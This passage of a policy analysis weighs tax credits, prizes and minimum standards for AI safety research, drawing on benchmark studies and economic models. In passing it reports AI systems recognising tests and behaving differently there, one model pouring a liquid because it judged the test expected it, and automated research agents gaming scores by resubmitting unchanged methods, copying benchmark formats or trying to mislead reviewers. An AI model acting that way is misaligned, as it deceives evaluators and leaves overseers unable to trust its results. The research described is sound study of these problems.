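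Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently, a problem Ren and colleagues had not studied. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks was frequently close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several distinct parts. But if a law rewarded low bias without naming a test, each developer could choose a test on which it already did well.

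The bias benchmark BBQ shows how hard it can be to tell what a test measures. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which one is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on BBQ accuracy followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models. In the 2024 study, BBQ's ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3 percent with capability, while its questions with a definite answer had a correlation of 76.8 percent. Officials would therefore have to specify which questions count.

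Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests ranked models in nearly the opposite order from benchmarks for avoiding needless refusals. If a government paid only for refusals, developers could earn the money with models that also refuse harmless questions.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to read records of what an AI agent did and decide whether each is unsafe. They found that, because about 53 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 real models.

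Officials could switch to balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, so the same program would score only 0.5. But balanced accuracy had a 71 percent correlation with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognised had only a 16 percent correlation with that test, but a program that always answered "safe" would get a perfect score on that measure.

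Money could also go to an unsafe model if it depended on a single score. Among 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm, but it was the worst at recognising harmless records and close to the worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its data. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent can score well because it is too weak to finish the task.

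Wang and colleagues, who call their analysis exploratory, also show that small comparisons are unreliable. They found a correlation of −64 percent between two safety measures with seven models, but 2 percent with 18. The 2024 study's sample of 26 chat models is also modest, so a regulator should not accept or reject a benchmark because its correlation is just above or below a cut-off.

Some newer tests seem to separate safety from capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how likely models are to take dangerous actions, and reports a correlation of only about 10 percent between safety and general quality. This fits a tentative suggestion by Ren and colleagues that tests of what a model tends to do correlate less with capability than tests of what it knows. But tests of behaviour are useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

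### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell whether records of AI conversations and computer work came from tests or from real use. A model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

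That measures what models can do when asked. They may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When testers asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. But spontaneous remarks about being tested fell from 11 to 2.3 percent. An auditor who only searched for such remarks would have concluded that test awareness was falling.

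The effect on behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots and found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 percent of the others. If those were its rates in official tests and in real use, it would meet a 30 percent limit in testing and exceed it afterwards. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be correct but that it was probably expected to pour a liquid in the test, and it poured the liquid.

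Safety training can make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. A prize based on those tests would pay for test recognition as well as safer behaviour. The paper argues that developers should narrow their safety claims when a model's behaviour depends on the test setting.

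Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. A regulator could similarly check a random sample of a model's real conversations after release, with protections for users' privacy. This would make a model's ability to detect when it is being tested less useful, but the results would arrive only after people had started using the model, and a small sample would miss rare behaviour.

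### Four things to reward or require

A government does not have to rely on test scores. It could base a credit or a standard on any of four things.

| Basis | What officials observe | How a developer could game it | When the information arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Salaries, compute use and invoices | Relabel other work or run useless tests | After each quarter or tax year |
| Completed procedures | Records that staff ran a test or hired an auditor | Do the cheapest version that counts | Usually before release |
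| Test results | Scores, preferably on questions the developer has not seen | Train on similar questions, resubmit until lucky, or make the model refuse too much | Hours to weeks after training |
| Harm avoided | Accidents and losses, compared with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise | Hide incidents or argue for a higher estimate | Years for common harms, perhaps never for rare catastrophes |

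Spending and procedures are the easiest to verify, but a developer can spend money and follow procedures without making anything safer. The public cares about avoided harm, which nobody can observe directly. Officials would have to estimate how many people a less safe model would have hurt, and a developer paid for having few incidents would have a reason to stop looking for them.

Test results seem like a good compromise because they arrive quickly and concern the model itself. Drug regulators also rely on test results, but a control group shows them how much patients would have improved without the drug. For AI, test quality matters more as the reward grows, because a larger reward encourages more effort to raise the score without reducing the risk.

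### When a reward for one task harms another

Rewarding results on an accurate test can also cause harm if other important work is not tested. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of teachers paid according to test scores, who may spend more time on basic skills and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the exams do not measure. A fixed salary could then be better than a bonus, even if the exam measures basic skills accurately.

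Suppose a developer has 100 safety researchers. Half work on making models resist jailbreaks, which a government can test, and half look for hidden goals in models, which it can't test. Each jailbreak researcher produces $1 million of public benefit a year, while each researcher looking for hidden goals produces $3 million. The government then offers a large reward for better jailbreak scores. The developer hires 20 more people for jailbreak work and moves 30 researchers to it from the search for hidden goals.

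| Policy | Researchers on jailbreaks | Researchers on hidden goals | Public benefit per year ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Reward for jailbreak scores | 100 | 20 | 160 |
| Credit for both kinds of work | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Demanding jailbreak standard | 80 | 20 | 140 |
| Modest jailbreak standard | 55 | 45 | 190 |

The reward increases the number of safety researchers from 100 to 120 but reduces the public benefit by $40 million. For every researcher added to work on jailbreaks, the search for hidden goals loses 0.6 researchers, whose work is worth $1.8 million. The reward would be worthwhile only if each jailbreak researcher produced more than $1.8 million in public benefit.

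Holmstrom and Milgrom express the same trade-off as a formula. If the score is perfectly reliable, the best reward for one more unit of measured work is:

value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × unmeasured work lost)

In the example, this is $1 million − ($3 million × 0.6), or −$0.8 million, so the government should offer no reward. If a jailbreak researcher produced $4 million of benefit, the best reward would be $2.2 million, still far below the work's full value. If the developer dislikes risk, a noisy score lowers the best reward further, because the noise makes the developer's payment depend partly on luck.

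A credit that covers both kinds of work at the same rate avoids this distortion. In the table, both teams grow to 60. But the tax service may reject claims for exploratory work with few records while accepting claims for standard tests with neat logs. The developer would then have a reason to move researchers towards the standard tests, much as if only those tests qualified.

A demanding standard can do more damage than a reward because it brings in no money for hiring, so the developer in the table meets it entirely by moving existing staff. But once the developer has met a standard, the standard gives it no reason to add more effort, whereas a reward for every extra point still does. A modest standard therefore takes only five people away from hidden goals.

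Weak incentives are best when the measured and unmeasured tasks compete for the same people, the unmeasured task matters a lot, and the developer already does some of it without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed payment is better than any bonus if the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured part. This might apply to a model that resists every jailbreak but pursues a hidden goal.

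However, weak incentives cannot protect unmeasured work that the developer isn't doing. The firm with five safety projects never funds project E, the tests of whether a model would evade human control, so rewarding its other projects cannot take anyone away from E. A narrow reward could displace more work at developers that already do some long-term safety research.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the remaining tasks to another. A government could pay outside companies based on how much they reduce jailbreaks, and give fixed grants to other groups looking for hidden goals in models. This would work less well if both groups had to hire from the same small pool of researchers. A government can also encourage unmeasured work by restricting competing activities. A cap on compute for capability research, for instance, would make safety research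 relatively more attractive without anyone having to measure it.

### Ten failures that automated researchers reduced

An experiment published in August 2026 suggests that rewards for results could work for some well-defined problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception, invented facts and compliance with jailbreaks. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, so the evidence is limited by the company studying its own models.

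For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and continued until those results stopped improving, for at most 48 hours.

The researchers made the score hard to game. They used three to five benchmarks for each failure and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. They combined the results using a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 40 percent. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

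On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and improved behaviour in almost all of a separate set of simulated conversations. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A government that tied a payment to one score could easily get an improvement that does not generalise either.

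The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers attempted. The comparison was uneven because each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts and was probably partly due to luck.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

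In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to guide its work, so this is weaker evidence than a hidden test would provide.

### Prizes, purchase commitments and result standards

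A government offering a prize for solving a specified problem could copy the experiment's rules by using several benchmarks, a hidden test and a check for lost capability. It would also have to limit entries. If a useless method has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, someone who submits it 20 times has a 64 percent chance of winning.

The prize should probably be small for failures that agents can already reduce. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so running five for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips. A $5 million prize for the same work would be almost entirely profit. People still had to choose the failures and assemble valid tests, so public money might achieve more by paying for that work.

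Prizes also make most sense for failures that do not disappear as models become more capable. In the 2024 study, more capable models were more sycophantic and no better at resisting jailbreaks. They were better at avoiding misconceptions, so a prize for that would have paid for progress that was coming anyway. Officials would need to repeat these measurements on current models before choosing which failures to target.

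With a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product at a set price if someone makes one that meets its requirements. This suits evaluations better than training methods, because a government testing body could use them itself. For example, it could promise to buy 500 test runs a year at $20,000 each, or $10 million in total, for a test that meets two requirements:

- It finds hidden goals in at least eight of ten models in which researchers have deliberately planted them.
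- Models can distinguish it from real use only slightly better than by guessing, according to a method like that of Li and colleagues.

A commitment like this could make a project such as E worth funding. The main risk is that planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident during training. The testing body could reduce this risk by asking different groups to plant goals in different ways and changing the models each year.

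A result standard could require every released model to stay below a set rate of sycophancy or compliance with jailbreaks on a hidden test. If known methods can easily meet the standard, it may not lead to much new research, but it would make careless developers adopt those methods. The standard would need to cover several failures, because reducing one can make another worse. In the trial on Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers rejected methods that significantly worsened any of the ten failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware of being tested. A regulator could apply the same checks, and would have to replace its tests as models became too capable for them.

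None of these policies can directly target a failure that nobody has described. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. A government could instead offer a reward for discovering a new failure, paid once an independent laboratory reproduces it. Claimants would have a reason to split one discovery into several, as drug companies split common diseases into rare subtypes, so the judges would need the power to combine similar claims.

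## What economic models find when they compare subsidies with minimum standards

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when a government should change a price, as a tax credit does, and when it should fix an amount, as a spending floor does. Most of this work was about pollution, but some economists now model AI companies to study similar choices. Their answers differ largely because they assume different things about who pays for accidents and what developers compete for.

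### If officials misjudge the cost

The economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* compares the damage that payments and requirements do when a government is unsure what compliance will cost. If officials knew every cost and benefit, the choice would not matter, because they could calculate the best amount of safety research and either require it or offer the payment that would produce it. If they misjudge the cost, a payment buys too much or too little research, while a requirement produces the planned amount even if a different amount would be better.

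Suppose each extra unit of safety work costs a developer $1 million more than the one before, and officials expect the tenth to cost $10 million. Officials cannot see what else the developer could do with its researchers and chips, so every unit is equally likely to cost $4 million more or $4 million less than they expect. If they pay $10 million a unit, the developer does six units when costs are high and 14 when they are low. If they require ten units, it does ten in both cases.

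Whether a subsidy or a minimum standard works better depends on how quickly the public benefit of another unit of research falls as the developer does more. The table gives the average loss compared with the best possible amount of research, treating the units as divisible.

| Public benefit of one more unit | Loss with a $10 million payment ($m) | Loss with a ten-unit requirement ($m) |
|---|---|---|
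| Always $10 million | 0 | 8 |
| $10 million at ten units, changing by $3 million with each unit above or below | 18 | 2 |

If each unit is always worth $10 million to the public, six units is the right amount for a developer with high costs, and requiring ten wastes money. Stopping at six is a serious mistake if the benefit per unit falls steeply as the developer does more, because one more unit would be worth about $22 million to the public and cost the developer only about $10 million.

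Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a payment over a requirement is:

variance of the cost error ÷ (2 × cost slope²) × (cost slope − benefit slope)

The cost slope is how much the cost rises with each extra unit, and the benefit slope is how much the benefit falls. In the example, the variance is 16 and the cost slope is 1, so the payment is $8 million better than the standard when the benefit slope is 0 and $16 million worse when it is 3.

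AI safety would resemble the steep case if harm rose sharply once safety work fell below some level. For example, a developer that did less than some minimum amount of testing might easily release a model that helps people make biological weapons. Officials should then require that minimum, even if it costs more than they expected. Well above the minimum, the benefit of further work probably changes more slowly, so a tax credit would be better there, and a government could combine it with the minimum standard.

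Nobody knows where that level is, but this uncertainty does not by itself favour either policy, because officials who underestimate the danger will set both the payment and the requirement too low. It does affect the choice when the danger is linked to the cost of safety work. If safety work tends to cost less when the danger is high, a fixed payment buys the most work when people need it most, which favours a payment. If the danger and the cost tend to rise together, the same payment buys the least work at those times, which favours a requirement. Danger and cost could rise together in a race between developers, when chips are most valuable for capability research and safety work may also be most urgent.

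The number of developers also matters. Suppose there are two, and the payment leads the one with high costs to do 6 units and the one with low costs to do 14. If the law instead requires 10 from each, the total is still 20 units but costs $16 million more. The payment is better if the public benefit depends on the total, as it would for findings that every developer can use. But if either developer could cause a catastrophe on its own, the one doing only 6 units is a particular danger, and a minimum for each developer makes more sense.

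*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extended the comparison to governments whose policies affect one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each government's best choice still depends on the slopes of its own benefits and costs. For a global risk, this could lead countries to choose the wrong policy. In the steep example, a country that counted only a quarter of the world's losses would use a benefit slope of 0.75 instead of 3. That is below the cost slope of 1, so it would choose a payment even though a requirement would be better for the world.

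All of this assumes that officials can count units of safety work, but for AI a floor may guarantee only the spending.

### A subsidy and a floor in the same market

Tsoy models ordinary AI accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. One provider supplies the underlying model to several competing businesses. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each business then negotiates a fee, adds safety training of its own and competes for customers. Accidents hurt the businesses through lost reputation or penalties. They do not hurt the provider directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

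If the provider has done no significant safety training, each business chooses this amount:

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

- k is the amount of safety training, measured by the number of examples the business collects.
- λ is the cost of collecting and training on one more example.
- b is the cost per unit of sales from accidents that more training could prevent, before the business does any training.
- A is the profit the business loses when its cost per unit of sales rises by $1.
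- β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases. If β is 1, doubling the training halves the preventable accidents.

The formula comes from minimising the combined cost of accidents and training, bA/k^β + λk. The business keeps adding training examples until the next one costs as much as it saves in accidents.

A 25 percent subsidy reduces λ by a quarter. With β at 1, training rises by a factor of √(4/3), or about 15.5 percent. A business that was spending $100 million on safety now does $115.5 million worth of safety work, and the government pays $28.9 million of that. Each extra dollar of research therefore costs the government about $1.87, because most of the subsidy goes to work the business would have done anyway. If the baseline could be measured perfectly, subsidizing only the increase would cost 25 cents per extra dollar.

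The result changes with β:

| β | Training needed to halve preventable accidents | Extra safety spending from a 25% subsidy | Government cost per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 21.1% | $1.43 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 15.5% | $1.87 |
| 2 | 1.4 times as much | 10.1% | $2.73 |

The subsidy adds least when training works quickly, because the benefit of further training runs out sooner. For any value of β, a 1 percent fall in price raises safety spending by less than 1 percent. Most studies of actual research tax credits find that the same fall raises research spending by 1 to 2 percent. Tsoy's formula may underestimate the response of small companies, since it covers only the expansion of existing training and not new projects that a subsidy makes profitable.

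A minimum standard could require the same $115.5 million, and the government would pay only for enforcement. With β at 1, a business that chooses to spend $100 million on safety also loses $100 million to preventable accidents. The table shows what happens to one business if its rivals' costs stay the same.

| Policy | Safety work ($m) | Accident costs ($m) | Change in profit ($m) | Government payment ($m) |
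|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% subsidy | 115.5 | 86.6 | +26.8 | 28.9 |
| Floor at the same level | 115.5 | 86.6 | −2.1 | 0 |
| Floor at twice the original level | 200 | 50 | −50 | 0 |

The subsidy and the matching floor produce the same research and prevent the same accidents, and differ only in who pays the $28.9 million. The floor costs the business just $2.1 million in profit because savings from fewer accidents offset most of the extra spending. A much higher floor costs far more, and Tsoy warns that strict rules could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. The government could also get the 15.5 percent increase by raising the cost of preventable accidents by a third, for example through fines, but this would reduce profits too.

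A subsidy also has to go to the right company. Suppose each business wants 100 units of safety training in its product and the provider supplies 30, so the business adds 70. If a subsidy or audit makes the provider supply 50, the business adds only 50, and its product is no safer. The provider's extra work can still save money by replacing training that several businesses would each have paid for, but products become safer only once the provider supplies more than 100 units. Until then, a credit has to go to the businesses to improve safety, and one limited to frontier developers would not reach them.

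If the provider already does all the training, subsidizing the provider does improve safety. Tsoy suggests the government could recover some of the subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

The model excludes catastrophic risk, so its results may not apply to the harms that companies have least reason to prevent. It also assumes perfect enforcement. A minimum standard costs the government little in the model partly because auditors can reliably check how likely accidents are. The model treats all companies as identical, which removes one advantage of a subsidy, namely that companies with low costs can do more of the work.

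### When a weak floor makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a provider and a specialist that adapts the provider's model for a particular use, such as medical screening. The companies first agree how to share revenue. The provider then invests in safety, and the specialist adds to it. Safer products earn more, but if a company doubles the amount of safety it adds, its safety costs quadruple.

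The table below uses the simplest example from Laufer and colleagues and assumes that the companies always share revenue equally. Each point of safety brings in $1 million. Adding 25 points costs a company $6.25 million, and adding 50 costs $25 million. Laufer and colleagues consider only minimum standards, so the last row applies their formulas to a subsidy.

| Policy | Provider adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Provider's profit ($m) | Specialist's profit ($m) |
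|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Floor of 40 for the specialist's product | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Floor of 100 for the specialist's product | 29 | 71 | 100 | 41.4 | 0 |
| Floors of 50 for the provider's model and 100 for the final product | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 25% subsidy for both | 33 | 33 | 67 | 25 | 25 |

A floor of 40 makes the final product less safe, even though the product already scores 50 without it. The provider can stop investing because the specialist now has to reach 40 alone. This saves the provider $6.25 million and loses it only $5 million in revenue, while the specialist loses most of its profit. In this example, any floor between 37.5 and 50 has this effect.

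Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, there is a weak minimum standard for the specialist that backfires. They also find weak standards that backfire in simulations where the companies can invest in performance as well as safety.

A minimum safety standard of 100 points for the specialist's product makes it safer, but the provider does only enough to keep the specialist in business. Setting standards for both companies works better, doubling safety and raising each company's profit by a third. Without binding standards, the companies could each promise to add 50 points, but once the provider had added its 50, the specialist would make more money by adding only 25. A binding standard prevents this, so each company would be willing to pay up to $6.25 million to have it.

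The subsidy also raises both companies' profits to $25 million, but it achieves less safety. It costs the government $5.6 million and adds $9.7 million of research, or 57 cents per extra dollar of research, compared with $1.87 in Tsoy's model. The subsidy rate is the same in both models, but the costs differ because the return on extra safety stays the same with each added point in this model and falls with each added example in Tsoy's. Without evidence on which model is closer to real safety research, neither figure reliably predicts what a credit would cost.

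Weak floors do not backfire in Tsoy's model, partly because businesses train up to the level they want however little the provider does, so a floor below that level changes nothing. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the specialist normally adds 25 points to whatever it receives, so a provider that did nothing would share the revenue from a 25-point product. With a floor of 40, the provider can do nothing and share the revenue from a 40-point product, with the specialist supplying all 40 points.

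The timing of the payment agreement also matters. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety training, so it earns less if it leaves more work to the businesses. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on their revenue shares first, and the provider keeps its share even if the specialist has to do more.

A business that pays for a finished model is closer to Tsoy's case, while a long-term partnership may be closer to the other. If officials cannot tell which case applies, they could set minimum standards at both levels, which avoids the case where a standard backfires. The frontier AI laws described earlier place duties on the model's developer, so they do not create the kind of standard that backfires.

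### Cheaper compute or cheaper safety research

Safety helps companies make money in both of those models. But in a race between frontier developers, safety work may slow a developer down. A subsidy can then do harm if the developer is free to spend it on moving faster.

In Jensen's model, developed with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, each developer buys compute and divides it between safety and performance. Better performance gives a developer a higher chance of winning the race, while a disaster costs everyone the prize. For each developer, the odds of avoiding a disaster are:

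constant × (safety compute)^α ÷ (performance compute)^(θβ)

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance, respectively, improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. This β is unrelated to Tsoy's. If the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely when θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1.5, and a developer has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. If a general compute subsidy leads the developer to use a third more compute for both safety and performance, that chance falls to about 79 percent. If the developer uses a third more compute for safety alone, the chance rises to about 82 percent, but a 21 percent increase in performance compute would cancel that gain.

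Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its rival often increases risk. Jensen measures caution by how difficult a developer believes safety is to achieve. The rival may do less safety work to keep up, and the subsidised developer may not do enough extra to compensate.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising a much more cautious developer is better than giving the same subsidy to its rival. If every developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the more cautious one is not always better. A large enough subsidy to any one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. But this works only if developers value performance solely as a way to beat their rivals. It also means the government would effectively be choosing the winner. Jensen found these results by solving the model for many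 sets of parameter values, so they are not general proofs.

These findings are about compute that developers can use for anything. A credit for safety research lowers the price of that research relative to other work, so Jensen's results do not show that it would increase risk. The credit could still free money for capability research. In the $100 million example from Tsoy's model, the subsidy reduces the business's own safety spending to $86.6 million, which frees $13.4 million for other uses. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, companies respond so strongly that their own safety spending rises, so the subsidy frees no money. Officials would therefore need to know how strongly developers respond to a credit to judge both this risk and the credit's cost.

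Jensen also describes a model by Han and colleagues that compares taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduce risk under some conditions, but only the taxes can hold back useful innovation.

### Why competing developers might want a common rule

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread across more companies, the companies put more into speed and AGI becomes more dangerous.

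Tsoy finds that competition can encourage safety, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals. But more competitors can also reduce each business's profits, and so reduce how much it invests. The two models differ mainly in whether safety helps a company compete. Tsoy's assumption that it does seems reasonable for invented facts or bad legal advice, but a race is the better comparison for research on rare catastrophes.

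With enough rivals, companies in the race model keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. For example, a company might stand to lose $100 billion in a catastrophe that its rivals have a 20 percent chance of causing. If it stays out of the race, its expected loss is $20 billion. Joining raises the chance of a catastrophe to 22 percent but also gives the company a 10 percent chance of a $50 billion prize. Its expected loss then falls to $17 billion, so it joins even though it would prefer that nobody raced.

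A rule that slows every company can help in this situation. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". The model also suggests that one company can make its rivals slow down by credibly committing to a safer pace. A published safety framework that the company can rewrite would probably not be credible enough.

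In this model, a minimum safety share would slow the race because companies can take resources for safety only from speed. In practice, a company could also take compute from serving customers and continue its capability research at the same pace. A minimum safety share may therefore need a separate limit on capability research to act as a common constraint.

A credit would give companies more resources, unless the government took the money back through other taxes. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. With only a few companies, extra resources can also make AGI safer when it arrives, because the companies spend some of them on safety. With many companies, extra resources make it less safe. But these resources can go to either speed or safety, so the results apply to a safety credit only to the extent that the credit frees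 money for other work.

A tax credit that speeds up safety research may still leave AI developers racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two companies that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the leading AI system gets ahead of it. If the companies are level with each other, they both pause when they are only slightly ahead of what is safe and both race when they are too far ahead. When the danger rises in proportion to how far ahead they are, racing remains possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

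In summarizing the model, Gan adds that companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. This is an argument for requiring evaluations and sharing the results with regulators, even if the evaluations do not lead to new safety research.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing companies may release AI too early when being first is a large advantage, but may also wait too long so they can learn from a rival's experience. A standard that delays release could help in the first case but worsen the second. When every company is waiting for another to go first, paying for early, closely monitored trials might be better.

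Choi and colleagues also find that a rush is more likely when companies use similar technology. This is one reason to prefer a technology-neutral standard.

The last column of this table gives the assumption that matters most to each model's policy preference.

| Model | Main assumptions | Policy it favours | What the preference depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | Officials misjudge costs but can count the work done | A payment if benefits change slowly, a requirement if they change quickly | How sharply harm rises when safety work falls short |
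| Tsoy | Identical businesses, ordinary accidents and perfect enforcement | A moderate floor or fines to save public money, a subsidy to protect profits | Auditors can reliably check accident risk |
| Laufer and colleagues | A provider and a specialist agree on revenue shares before investing | Floors for both | Neither company can otherwise hold the other to a promise |
| Jensen | Developers divide compute between safety and winning a race | No general compute subsidy if safety gets much harder as performance improves | How much harder safety becomes |
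| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Companies divide limited resources between speed and safety | Common constraints, and sometimes fewer companies | Safety work takes resources away from speed |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two companies choose their speed while safety advances at a fixed rate | Coordinated pacing, since faster safety research may not be enough | Each company considers only its own profits |
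| Choi and colleagues | Companies choose when to release AI and can learn from rivals | Later release in a rush, earlier trials when everyone waits | Whether being first is worth more than learning from others |
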